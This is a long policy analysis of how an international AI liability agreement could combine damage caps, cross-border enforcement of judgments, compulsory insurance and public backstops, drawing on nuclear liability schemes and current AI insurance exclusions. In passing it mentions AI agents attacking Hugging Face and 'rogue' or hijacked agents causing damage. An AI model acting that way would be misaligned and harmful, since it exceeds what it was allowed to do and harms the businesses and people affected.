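After the Titanic sank in 1912, its British owner asked an American court to limit its liability under American law to about $92,000, roughly the value of the recovered lifeboats and the fares. The limit under British law was much higher. The Supreme Court ruled in 1914 that the American limit could apply to claims in American courts, even though the ship was British. Some victims therefore had good reason to sue in England. An AI agreement with different caps in different countries would likewise lead parties to look for the court that favored them, so its members should adopt one cap and one rule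 on where cases are heard.

Courts in the EU generally apply the law of the country where the damage happened, including its limits on liability. A German court hearing a claim over damage in a country outside the agreement would usually apply that country's law, without the agreement's cap. The cap would therefore reduce a developer's liability only for damage in countries that had signed, which gives developers a reason to lobby other governments to join. For injuries to people inside the EU, a cap conflicts with the Product Liability Directive. The EU could resolve this by amending the directive or by signing the agreement itself, since agreements the EU concludes take priority over its directives.

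Victims also need a way to collect damages, and existing treaties are a poor fit for Weil's proposal that countries enforce each other's liability judgments. Members of the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention enforce many of each other's civil judgments, but its rule for injuries generally requires that the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court decided the case. A developer could argue that it made its decisions in California, so an Australian judgment would not qualify. The rule also covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, which excludes most losses from a cyberattack. The United States has signed the convention but not ratified it, and China is not a member.

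American and Chinese courts have nevertheless enforced each other's judgments in some cases. After an American-made helicopter crashed into the Yangtze in 1994, a Chinese court ordered the maker, Robinson Helicopter, to pay about $6.5 million, and a federal court in California enforced the judgment in 2009. In 2017 a court in Wuhan cited that case when it enforced a California judgment in return. Enforcing a $500 million judgment against a leading AI company would be far more sensitive, and a government could try to block it on national security grounds.

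An AI agreement should therefore oblige each member's courts to enforce other members' judgments up to the cap, with narrow exceptions such as fraud or an unfair trial. If a country's courts refuse to enforce a valid judgment against one of its developers, that country's developers should lose the cap in the country where the victims live. This would protect buyer countries best, but victims could still go unpaid if the developer lacked the money.

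## What insurers cover and what they exclude

A developer without enough money to compensate victims can still do so if its insurance covers the harm. But insurers wrote most of today's business policies before companies used generative AI, and they are now deciding which of its mistakes to cover.

### How a liability policy works

A company with liability insurance pays a yearly premium, and the insurer pays the damages the company owes to others, and usually the company's legal fees, up to a limit. If the company owes a customer $14 million and its policy has a $10 million limit, the insurer pays $10 million and the company still owes the other $4 million. A $10 million liability cap would instead reduce what the company owes to $10 million, and the customer would lose the other $4 million.

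Companies buy separate policies for separate kinds of harm. General liability insurance covers injuries to outsiders, damage to their property, and some other harms such as defamation. Errors and omissions insurance covers clients' losses from bad professional work, directors and officers insurance covers claims against executives, and cyber insurance covers hacking and data breaches. Large companies add umbrella or excess policies, which pay once the policy underneath reaches its limit.

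Most of these policies do not mention AI but may still cover losses it causes, which is known as silent cover. Suppose a garden shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, the mixture gives off toxic gas, and the customer wins $3 million from the shop. The shop's general liability policy covers injuries and has no clause about chatbots, so the insurer will probably have to pay for a risk it never priced. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, notes that employment insurance may also cover discrimination by an AI hiring tool.

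*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times, gives a similar figure from the insurance broker Aon for all insured AI risk. Both figures describe risk that insurers already carry, so they don't mean that 90% of AI losses are uninsured. Both sources also have a financial interest in selling AI insurance, since Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, and Aon earns money by arranging cover.

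In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, insurers acknowledged that they collect little data on how their customers use AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS.

Silent cover can fail because of how a policy defines "user". After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check that definition in their cyber policies. If "user" means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover damage by a rogue agent.

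### The wording of the exclusions

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that most American business insurers use. Its three optional AI exclusions for general liability insurance took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy.

| Exclusion | Policy | What the insurer no longer pays for |
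| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability | Injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability | Only harms such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Injury and property damage, if they arise out of generative AI |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary | Any claim involving the actual or alleged use or development of AI |

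The garden shop would have to pay the $3 million itself if its policy included CG 40 47. With CG 40 48 instead, the shop would still be covered, because the customer suffered a physical injury.

The ISO forms define generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", as quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big “I”, an association of insurance agents. This definition covers nearly every frontier model. The phrase "arising out of" widens the exclusion further, because AI need not be the main cause. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, gives the example of an AI-assisted drawing whose error contributes to a structural failure. The insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even if engineers had checked and approved the drawing. The insurer Hamilton has used the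 phrase "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse.

Berkley's exclusion goes further. It applies to AI use "by any person or entity", so a supplier's use might count, and to "alleged" use, so a plaintiff's accusation could be enough. For a company whose business is developing AI, such a clause would remove most of the policy's value. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who specialises in insurance disputes, told Carrier Management (2026) that courts have yet to decide a leading case on how far any of these exclusions reach.

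### Filing an exclusion and using it

American states regulate insurance, and most insurers have to file new wording in each state where they want to use it. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026. The records came from the District of Columbia and every state except Minnesota, and 2,369 of them were in force. The count can include one insurer's exclusion dozens of times, once for each state. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026.

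Regulators have rarely refused these requests. They approved more than 80% of those counted by The Information, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In a different sample from January to April 2026, they approved 41% and refused under 1%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Many of the remaining requests were probably still awaiting a decision. Regulators' reasons for refusing included overly broad wording and missing definitions of generative AI.

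An insurer can leave an approved exclusion unused or add it only to the policies of its riskiest customers. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer AIG asked for permission to use the exclusion but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" it. An AIG spokesman later said that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were using them. Three months later, the law firm Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* still described the rollout as "limited". Testudo, a British startup that sells AI cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately.

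Exclusions could reduce cover the most in umbrella and excess policies, which accounted for about 40% of the generative AI exclusions that insurers filed in the January to April sample. Suppose a company has a $2 million general liability policy and $48 million of excess cover above it. If only the excess insurers exclude AI, the company's cover for a $30 million AI accident falls from $30 million to $2 million.

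### Businesses that use AI

The ISO exclusions mainly affect businesses that use other companies' models, and these businesses' contracts also limit what they can recover from the developers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers have similar terms, according to CSIS. If the garden shop paid $6,000 a year for its chatbot, it could recover at most $6,000 of the $3 million from the developer. Large developers make an exception for copyright and similar claims, which they promise to cover for their customers.

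Frontier developers' contracts already cap their liability to customers, without requiring the developers to pass an audit. An injured person who signed no such contract could still sue the developer directly, and an international agreement that limited damages would affect that claim.

A business that loses cover may keep using AI. CSIS argues that for many companies an activity without insurance is effectively prohibited, and that insurers have therefore become the main regulators of AI use in the United States. This argument fits industries where customers demand proof of insurance, such as construction, better than it fits the garden shop, whose owner may not notice a new clause until after an accident.

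### Frontier developers

Frontier developers also have ordinary business insurance, but they can't buy nearly enough of it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is more than the $120 million of cyber cover that large American companies have on average, according to Swiss Re figures in Digital Insurance. But Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds in a single copyright settlement, and specialist insurers put the potential liabilities of the biggest developers in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars.

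Anthropic warned in its registration statement that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover (quoted in National Law Review). It added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies file these statements before they sell shares to the public, and tend to list every conceivable danger in them, partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. But people who sell insurance agree that cover is short. Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's insurance brokerage, sees "too little capacity in every aspect of the risk", though he adds that this is changing. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo says that the billions of dollars of cover the largest developers want to buy don't exist "on planet Earth".

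Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. That is a tenth of the $500 million cap in the earlier illustration. Some of the new specialist insurers exclude developers. Testudo, for example, planned its first policies for companies that use generative AI, excluding those that build it or modify the underlying models.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can pass some of the risk on to reinsurers, which insure other insurers. The developer still funds the rest, so if a disaster bankrupts it, victims can count only on what the captive has already set aside for that part.

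The biggest developers can pay for many accidents themselves, but without insurance they lack an outside party that would lose money if the model failed. Insurers often test a model with simulated tasks before they set a price, which gives them their own kind of audit. The effect of insurance on safety depends on the terms. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could sometimes refuse directors and officers cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally. He meant this to put pressure on companies, but it could also discourage staff from writing down problems, and auditors depend on those records.

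### Why insurers hold back

Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, judged generative AI by nine standard tests of whether private companies can insure a risk. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three tests outright and clearly passed only one. The failed tests included those on the size of the largest possible loss and on how much insurers know about their customers.

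Insurers worry about the largest possible loss from AI because many customers may suffer losses at the same time. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss from AI. The insurer pays out $100 million a year on average, so it needs about $10,000 a year from each customer to cover claims. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $125 million in a year. If every customer relies on the same model and the losses come from one flaw, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer would need a hundred years of premiums to cover the bad year.

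Customers use different models, but Trout and colleagues note that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. If three providers each served a third of the customers in the example, a flaw in one model would still cost $3.3 billion, or less if the flaw did not affect all of that model's users. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a co-author, has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses at the same time.

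An AI audit would not remove this risk, and mutual recognition could increase it. If four countries accept one audit, a flaw the auditors missed can reach customers in all four.

The loss records are also short and hard to interpret. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, and concludes that the price of cover is a guess. The list exaggerates the difficulty of pricing by mixing different risks. The largest loss came from a copyright dispute over how Anthropic trained its models, and another was a $25 million fraud by criminals who used fake video of executives. An insurer would price these risks separately, but it would still have little data to use. By Testudo's count, American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but they mostly concern matters such as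 copyright and privacy, so they are of little use for estimating what a rogue agent might cost.

Even a good record would soon go out of date. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks agents can finish alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, an insurer that priced a 12-month policy for an agent doing one-hour tasks could be covering one that does eight-hour tasks by the end of the year. Kalinich, the Aon executive, argued in his Senate testimony (2025) that insurers' risk models "cannot be static" when AI models keep changing. Insurers may also be unable to examine the newest models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking skills, and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that such restrictions leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

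After an accident, insurers also have to work out whose fault it was. Rosanes explains in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that a business may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the business gave the agent too much access. Some insurers want to exclude losses that begin with a fault in the developer's model. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers cannot enforce such a clause without logs showing what the model did. An agreement could make keeping those logs a condition of the audit, which would help insurers, courts and foreign governments.

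Logs and audits would also give insurers information they lack. Companies with the riskiest AI have the most reason to buy cover, and a company may become less careful once it has a policy. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use audit reports to decide whom to cover. But insurers may not insist on audits, because customers dislike them. Before launch, Testudo promoted its policy as one without invasive, time-consuming audits.

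### The argument against excluding AI

Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions. In an October 2026 letter to leading insurers, Studer called them a "backward step" that would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposes them. Studer's main argument, reported by Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, is that AI is becoming part of ordinary work, so it will be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. For example, if a tired engineer approves a bad drawing that an AI helped to make and the structure collapses, both contributed to the loss. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, noted "very limited claim activity to date".

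Lam, the Verisk executive, counters that without exclusions, some insurers might refuse to cover a customer at all. A garden shop that uses a chatbot is better off with a policy that excludes AI than with no policy. Which argument is stronger depends on whether other insurers will take the business. McMullin expects some of them to charge extra for AI risk instead of excluding it, which would limit how far the exclusions spread.

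Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in broad policies. Still, its threat to move clients makes it costly for an insurer to exclude AI before its competitors do. This pressure helps businesses that use AI far more than it helps frontier developers. Too few insurers are willing to risk billions of dollars on developers, and better policy wording would not change that.

### New policies in Europe, America and China

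Much of the new cover comes from European insurers. Munich Re has sold aiSure since 2018. It agrees on a target with the customer, such as an error rate, for a particular use of AI, and pays if the system misses it. This avoids much of the argument about fault. CFC, a British insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Beazley, also British, asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them. AXA XL, part of the French insurer AXA, has covered some breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2024, but only for companies that build or run their own generative models, so a business that only uses ChatGPT does not qualify.

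Among the newer specialists, Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and AIUC up to $50 million per customer. Each insurer tends to focus on a few risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that Munich Re emphasises model performance, Armilla emphasises false outputs and broader AI liability, and Coalition, a cyber insurer, emphasises deepfakes. A business might need several policies and could still have a gap between them. Hunton warns that some policies cover only a named model used for its stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Few customers could explain a frontier model, and Anthropic concedes that developers cannot fully control such a model's output.

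China is using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. In March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI as a priority and pilot zones around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong. Premiums for all technology insurance had already grown by about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7% for the whole insurance industry. PICC, a large state-controlled insurer, has piloted cover for AI-generated content that infringes copyright, uses someone's likeness or damages a reputation. It would not cover the losses of the hospitals in the earlier illustration, whose computers an attacker shut down.

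The difference matters for an international agreement that requires developers to have insurance. Beijing could make the requirement easier for Chinese developers to meet than for American ones by ordering its state insurers to cover them. But a policy sold on government orders is weak evidence that the insurer thinks the developer is safe.

### The path cyber insurance took

Many insurers expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers excluded digital losses from general liability policies while specialists built a separate product. Large data breaches between 2013 and 2017, at companies such as Target and Equifax, gave insurers the records they needed to set prices. By the late 2010s, businesses bought cyber insurance routinely.

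The comparison with cyber insurance has limits. When ISO excluded cyber losses from general liability policies, businesses could already buy separate cyber cover, but Trades Coverage found no equivalent standard product for contractors who lose their AI cover. AI also changes much faster, so a market that takes 20 years to mature would be of little use for the models now on sale.

Cyber insurance also did little to improve security. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and seldom enforced them consistently. Insurers may have helped finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransom payments. AI insurers could repeat these failures if they sold cover without checking customers' safeguards. An agreement that relies on insurers to police developers should therefore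 state what insurers have to check.

The cyber insurance market also suggests that cover for frontier developers may stay limited. That market is more than two decades old, yet large American companies have an average limit of $120 million, less than OpenAI already had in 2025. Trout and colleagues think AI limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers pool incident data and agree on standards, but they still expect governments to provide most of the money for the largest disasters.

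## Combining a cap with insurance and public money

Insurers currently offer a frontier developer at most a few hundred million dollars of cover for AI risks, while a liability cap high enough to keep developers careful could be $10 billion or more. An agreement that uses a cap has to settle who would pay the difference.

### What a cap changes for insurers

A cap puts an upper limit on claims against a developer, which might bring insurers back, because they worry most about unlimited losses. However, an insurer that sells a $50 million policy can already lose only about $50 million, so a $10 billion cap changes little for it. That policy would cover 0.5% of the cap, and the $300 million of insurance that OpenAI reportedly has would cover 3%. A $500 million cap could change more, since ten insurers with $50 million each could cover all of it.

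Even with a cap, an insurer owes nothing for AI losses if the developer's policy excludes them, so victims depend on what the developer owns. Cover can also fail without an AI exclusion. In February 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction, as CSIS notes. A cap makes no difference to victims if an uninsured developer's assets are smaller than both the harm and the cap. For example, if a developer with $2 billion in assets causes $5 billion of harm under a $10 billion cap, victims collect $2 billion.

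A cap on the developer's liability could leave other companies' insurers worse off. Hospitals that cannot collect more from the developer will look for someone else to sue, such as the business whose AI agent an attacker hijacked. An insurer that covers 1,000 businesses using the same model could face 1,000 such claims, and the cap would not limit any of them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the frontier companies they buy from to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An agreement could also make this insurance a condition of the cap. A developer whose insurer added an AI exclusion would then have to find another policy or lose the cap. The condition would be useless if insurers did not sell enough cover, as happened with nuclear power in the 1950s.

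### The American nuclear scheme

When the United States wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, insurers offered about $60 million of cover per plant, far less than a bad accident could cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government money and capped liability at the total. For large reactors, Congress later replaced the government's share with payments from the industry.

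NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the federal regulator of nuclear power, describes the current layers:

- Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance for harm to outsiders.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, this adds about $15 billion.
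- If a court finds that this may still be too little, the owners pay up to 5% more.
- After that, Congress has committed only to decide whether to provide more help.

The total is more than $16 billion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives $15.35 billion because it counts 94 reactors and lists the extra 5% separately.

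Federal regulations also require every owner to show each year that it could pay its share, for example with a letter of credit (eCFR, 2026). If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property. The NRC can also suspend the licence of an operator without adequate cover.

But owners have to pay at most about $24.7 million per reactor per year for one accident. The pool can raise about $2.3 billion a year, so the full $15 billion would take seven years to arrive. Victims of a $10 billion accident could wait more than four years for the last of their money unless someone advanced it.

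The scheme has paid for one serious accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, out of $140 million available, so the industry pool did not have to contribute. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

Ordinary American property and liability policies all exclude nuclear accidents, but this does little harm because Price-Anderson coverage applies instead. An AI exclusion would do just as little harm if every developer had to carry a separate policy for the same losses.

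### Whether the nuclear cap weakened safety

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that a cap need not make a company less careful. If legislators set the cap well above what the company could pay anyway and require the company to buy insurance, it faces a larger cost than it would without the cap and the insurance requirement. Trout suggests that a cap much above $200 billion would do little to make companies more careful and would mainly discourage them from developing AI at all. That figure is 20 times the $10 billion cap in the earlier example, so his argument does not support a low cap.

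Nuclear insurers also do some of a regulator's work. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the $500 million policies, sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. The industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also inspects plants. In one case, after managers ignored its warnings, it went to the company's board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. Owners have a financial reason to watch each other, since any of them might have to pay up to $158 million per reactor for another owner's accident.

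Still, Three Mile Island happened 22 years after Congress passed the cap, and the industry set up the institute only after the accident. Federal regulators could shut down unsafe reactors throughout that time. Nobody can observe how safe American reactors would have been without the cap. The record is therefore good evidence that companies can operate carefully under a cap when a strict regulator oversees them, but weak evidence about what a cap does without such a regulator.

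*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares frontier AI with nuclear power. It says the cap helps victims get paid quickly but leaves a gap between the money available and the damage an accident could do.

### Where AI differs from nuclear power

A reactor accident starts at one known place under one regulator, but CSIS points out that a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that share neither a location nor a regulator. Legislators would have to define which losses belong to the same catastrophe before any money could be paid out. Vague wording can lead to expensive disputes. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a 2017 cyberattack fell under a policy's exclusion for acts of war, and they settled the roughly $1.4 billion dispute only in January 2024.

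An AI pool would also have far fewer members than the nuclear one. If eight frontier developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe almost $1.9 billion, about twelve times what a nuclear operator owes per reactor. The largest could afford it, but a smaller one might go bankrupt because of a rival's mistake. One attack could also hit several developers at once, leaving them less able to pay when the money was needed.

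Nuclear law makes the operator the only party that victims can sue, which suits a plant that one company runs. An AI model's customers decide what it may do and which systems it can reach, and they would have less reason to be careful if they could not be sued. Trout would make developers the only liable party for "Critical AI Occurrences" alone, which are events that cause or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. This limits the weaker incentive for customers to the cases where victims most need one clear defendant.

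The American government does not license frontier models, so it has no licence to suspend if a developer's cover lapses. Insurers also know much more about reactors, and have no comparable record with which to price cover for a frontier developer. In 2025 the average nuclear site paid about $1.5 million for its $500 million of cover, or 0.3%. At that price, premiums would fund one full payout for every 333 years that a site operates, before insurers' own costs.

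### The nuclear conventions

Several treaties extend the nuclear approach across borders. *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), by the nuclear transport industry body WNTI, sets out their common principles. The operator alone is liable, without proof of fault, and must hold insurance or other financial security. The treaties set minimum liability amounts, and each country can choose a higher cap or no cap.

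| Convention | Minimum liability of an operator | Some members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris Convention | €700 million | France, Germany, Sweden |
| Vienna Convention of 1963 | $5 million at the 1963 gold price | Russia, Brazil, Ukraine |
| Revised Vienna Convention of 1997 | About $400 million | Poland, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Convention on Supplementary Compensation | About $400 million, plus a shared fund | United States, Japan, India |

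The shared fund has 12 member countries: Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. It would add about $160 million after an accident, around 1% of the American total.

A liability cap can lose value through inflation. Canada's limit for power reactors has stayed at 1 billion Canadian dollars since 2020 without adjustment, according to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Nuclear Liability and Compensation Act* (2026). The Vienna Convention's $5 million is tied to the price of gold, so it would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars today.

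China belongs to none of these conventions, although its rules follow similar principles. An operator owes at most 300 million yuan, and the state adds up to 800 million yuan, or more if the State Council approves, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2011 entry on China. The total is roughly $150 million, about 1% of the American amount. China's new atomic energy law, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国原子能法* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Its Article 57 establishes a system of liability for nuclear damage but gives no amounts. An AI agreement that needed China to accept a large, compulsory layer of cover would therefore go beyond what China has accepted for nuclear power.

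India's nuclear law offers the closest parallel to the bargain between audits and caps. An earlier law let operators recover money from suppliers after an accident, and this open-ended liability was a key reason foreign reactor companies hesitated to enter the market, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*. The 2025 SHANTI Act narrowed that risk and capped operators' liability at about $12 million to $360 million, depending on plant size, according to CSIS's *Back in Play*. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that a foreign design must be certified by the regulator in its country of origin and already operate somewhere. The government will review the caps every five years.

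India's experience supports the idea that companies care about liability when they choose markets. But India requires a foreign certificate without promising to treat it as sufficient, so it gives up less control than a country would under mutual recognition.

### Paying for a small, a large and a catastrophic loss

The table below shows an illustrative split of the losses from one event, assuming that the developer is liable and can pay. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the developer pays the rest up to a $10 billion cap. An industry pool covers the next $20 billion and the government the $20 billion after that. The insurer and pool limits are similar to figures that CSIS reports from the work of Trout and colleagues on insuring AI agents, which are roughly $500 million and the low tens of billions. The developer's cap and the government's limit are invented.

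| Who pays | Loss of $200 million | Loss of $5 billion | Loss of $60 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insurers | $200 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developer | nothing | $4.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Industry pool | nothing | nothing | $20 billion |
| Government | nothing | nothing | $20 billion |
| Nobody | nothing | nothing | $10 billion |

Victims of the $60 billion disaster would recover five sixths of their losses. If eight developers shared the pool equally, each would owe $2.5 billion. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other seven would owe about $2.9 billion each. The developers might need years to pay, so the government would probably have to advance the money.

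The scheme works much less well when the developer cannot pay up to its cap. The next table shows how much victims would not recover.

| Developer's own money | Insurance | Loss of $200 million | Loss of $5 billion | Loss of $60 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least $10 billion | Yes or no | nothing | nothing | $10 billion |
| $2 billion | Yes | nothing | $2.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
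| $2 billion | No | nothing | $3 billion | $18 billion |
| $100 million | Yes | nothing | $4.4 billion | $19.4 billion |
| $100 million | No | $100 million | $4.9 billion | $19.9 billion |

Insurance determines whether a small developer's victims are paid in full after an ordinary accident. In a catastrophe, insurance matters much less than the gap in this design, which leaves nobody to cover losses between the most the developer can pay and the $10 billion at which the pool begins to pay.

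One solution is for the pool to start paying once the developer's money runs out, and then recover what it can from the developer, as the NRC does when an owner defaults. For the developer with $2 billion and insurance, the pool would pay the remaining $2.5 billion of the $5 billion loss. The other developers would dislike paying for a weaker rival. They could demand proof of its finances and its audit results before admitting it to the pool. If the cap were available only to members, this would give them real power over a careless company.

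### How audits and insurance affect each other

Audit results can help insurers tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose half of the developers have a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million loss and the other half have a 4% chance. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge all of them at least $12.5 million a year. The careful developers, whose expected losses are $5 million a year, may decide not to buy insurance, and the insurer would then have to charge the careless ones $20 million. With reliable audits, the insurer could charge careful developers $5 million and careless ones $20 million, and a careless developer could save $15 million a year by reducing its risk to 1%.

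Mutual recognition would give insurers in every member country the same evidence. Insurers would need more than a certificate to set prices, because a certificate only shows that a developer passed. An agreement should let them see the test results, with the dangerous details removed.

An insurer can also act as a second check on the auditor, because it loses money if the audit is wrong. The specialist insurer AIUC already makes cover depend on certification against its own standard for AI agents, with outside evaluations every quarter. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, urges insurers to require good risk management instead of excluding AI from cover. It notes that before the 2008 financial crisis, insurers guaranteed mortgage securities whose risks they could not assess. If insurers in four countries priced their policies from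 one flawed audit, they would all make the same mistake, so they should run some tests themselves.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the pressure an insurer puts on a company, by inspecting it, raising its premium or refusing to cover it, outweighs the carelessness that insurance can encourage. He expects this to be most likely for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, since customers already punish companies for everyday faults in their products. His employer, AIUC, would gain from rules that rely on insurers, though he says it did not fund the research.

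Insurance can create demand for audits too. Brundage and colleagues expect that once businesses know they carry AI risks themselves, they will prefer audited models. This does little to influence developers without business customers, such as Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise releasing products.

David Sacks suggested enforcing the voluntary accord between Trump and the AI companies by denying directors and officers insurance cover for problems that had been reported internally, according to the Hindustan Times. An executive who ignored a report might then have to pay for a lawsuit personally, which is a strong reason to fix the problem or to keep it from being recorded.

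An agreement could discourage concealment by protecting a company's cover if it promptly reports a problem and acts on it, and removing that cover if it hides one. American aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots who report near misses get some protection from enforcement. Tens of thousands of reports arrive every year.

Losing directors and officers cover doesn't directly hurt victims, but the policy that pays them needs a different rule. In many countries, a motor insurer must compensate a drunk driver's victim and can then recover the money from the driver. An AI insurer could likewise pay the hospitals first, then pursue the developer for breaking the policy's terms.

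### Compulsory insurance without a cap

Germany, Japan and Switzerland require nuclear operators to hold a fixed amount of cover but leave their liability unlimited. A German power station needs €2.5 billion in cover. The fixed amount limits the insurer's risk, and victims can still claim against the operator's other assets.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster tested this approach. Japan required 120 billion yen of cover for the plant, and compensation has come to more than 10 trillion yen. The operator, Tepco, had unlimited liability but could not pay, so the government supplied money and took control of the company. Unlimited liability still let the government hold Tepco responsible for the whole bill.

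Trout's 2024 paper argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and they would be if developers had to insure their full liability. But a law can require $500 million of cover without limiting what victims may claim beyond it. For victims of a rich developer, this is clearly better than a cap. The main advantage of a cap is still that it may persuade developers and governments to join.

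If the law required more cover than insurers would sell, it would in effect ban developers that could not self-insure. Britain phased in a higher requirement for nuclear operators, starting at €700 million in 2022 and adding €100 million a year until it reaches €1.2 billion. AI rules could similarly start near today's $300 million and rise as the insurance market grows.

Trout favours an insurance requirement covering only catastrophes, which insurers usually exclude, and a single specialised insurer, ideally one that the developers own together. He would also stop a developer from meeting the requirement with a captive insurer that covers nobody else, because it brings in no outside money and no outside inspector. Having one insurer would reduce the kind of competition over lax terms that weakened cyber insurance, but it would also create a monopoly whose prices the government might have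 to regulate.

### A public backstop

Governments have brought insurers back by promising to cover the worst losses. After the IRA bombed London's financial district in 1992 and 1993, reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and the British government backed a new pool called Pool Re. The United States passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act after the September 2001 attacks.

Taxpayers who fund a backstop carry a risk even if no disaster happens, and someone should be paying for that risk. If the government's $20 billion layer in the illustration had a 0.5% chance a year of being used up, it would cost $100 million a year on average. Eight developers could cover that with a fee of $12.5 million each a year. Without a fee, the backstop is a subsidy. CSIS reports that Trout and colleagues consider the American terrorism insurance scheme a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders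 less careful.

The developer may also take more risks if it expects a rescue. Governments cannot completely avoid this problem by refusing to legislate, because they may step in after a disaster anyway, as Japan did. A written backstop at least lets them charge for it and withhold it from developers that fail their audits.

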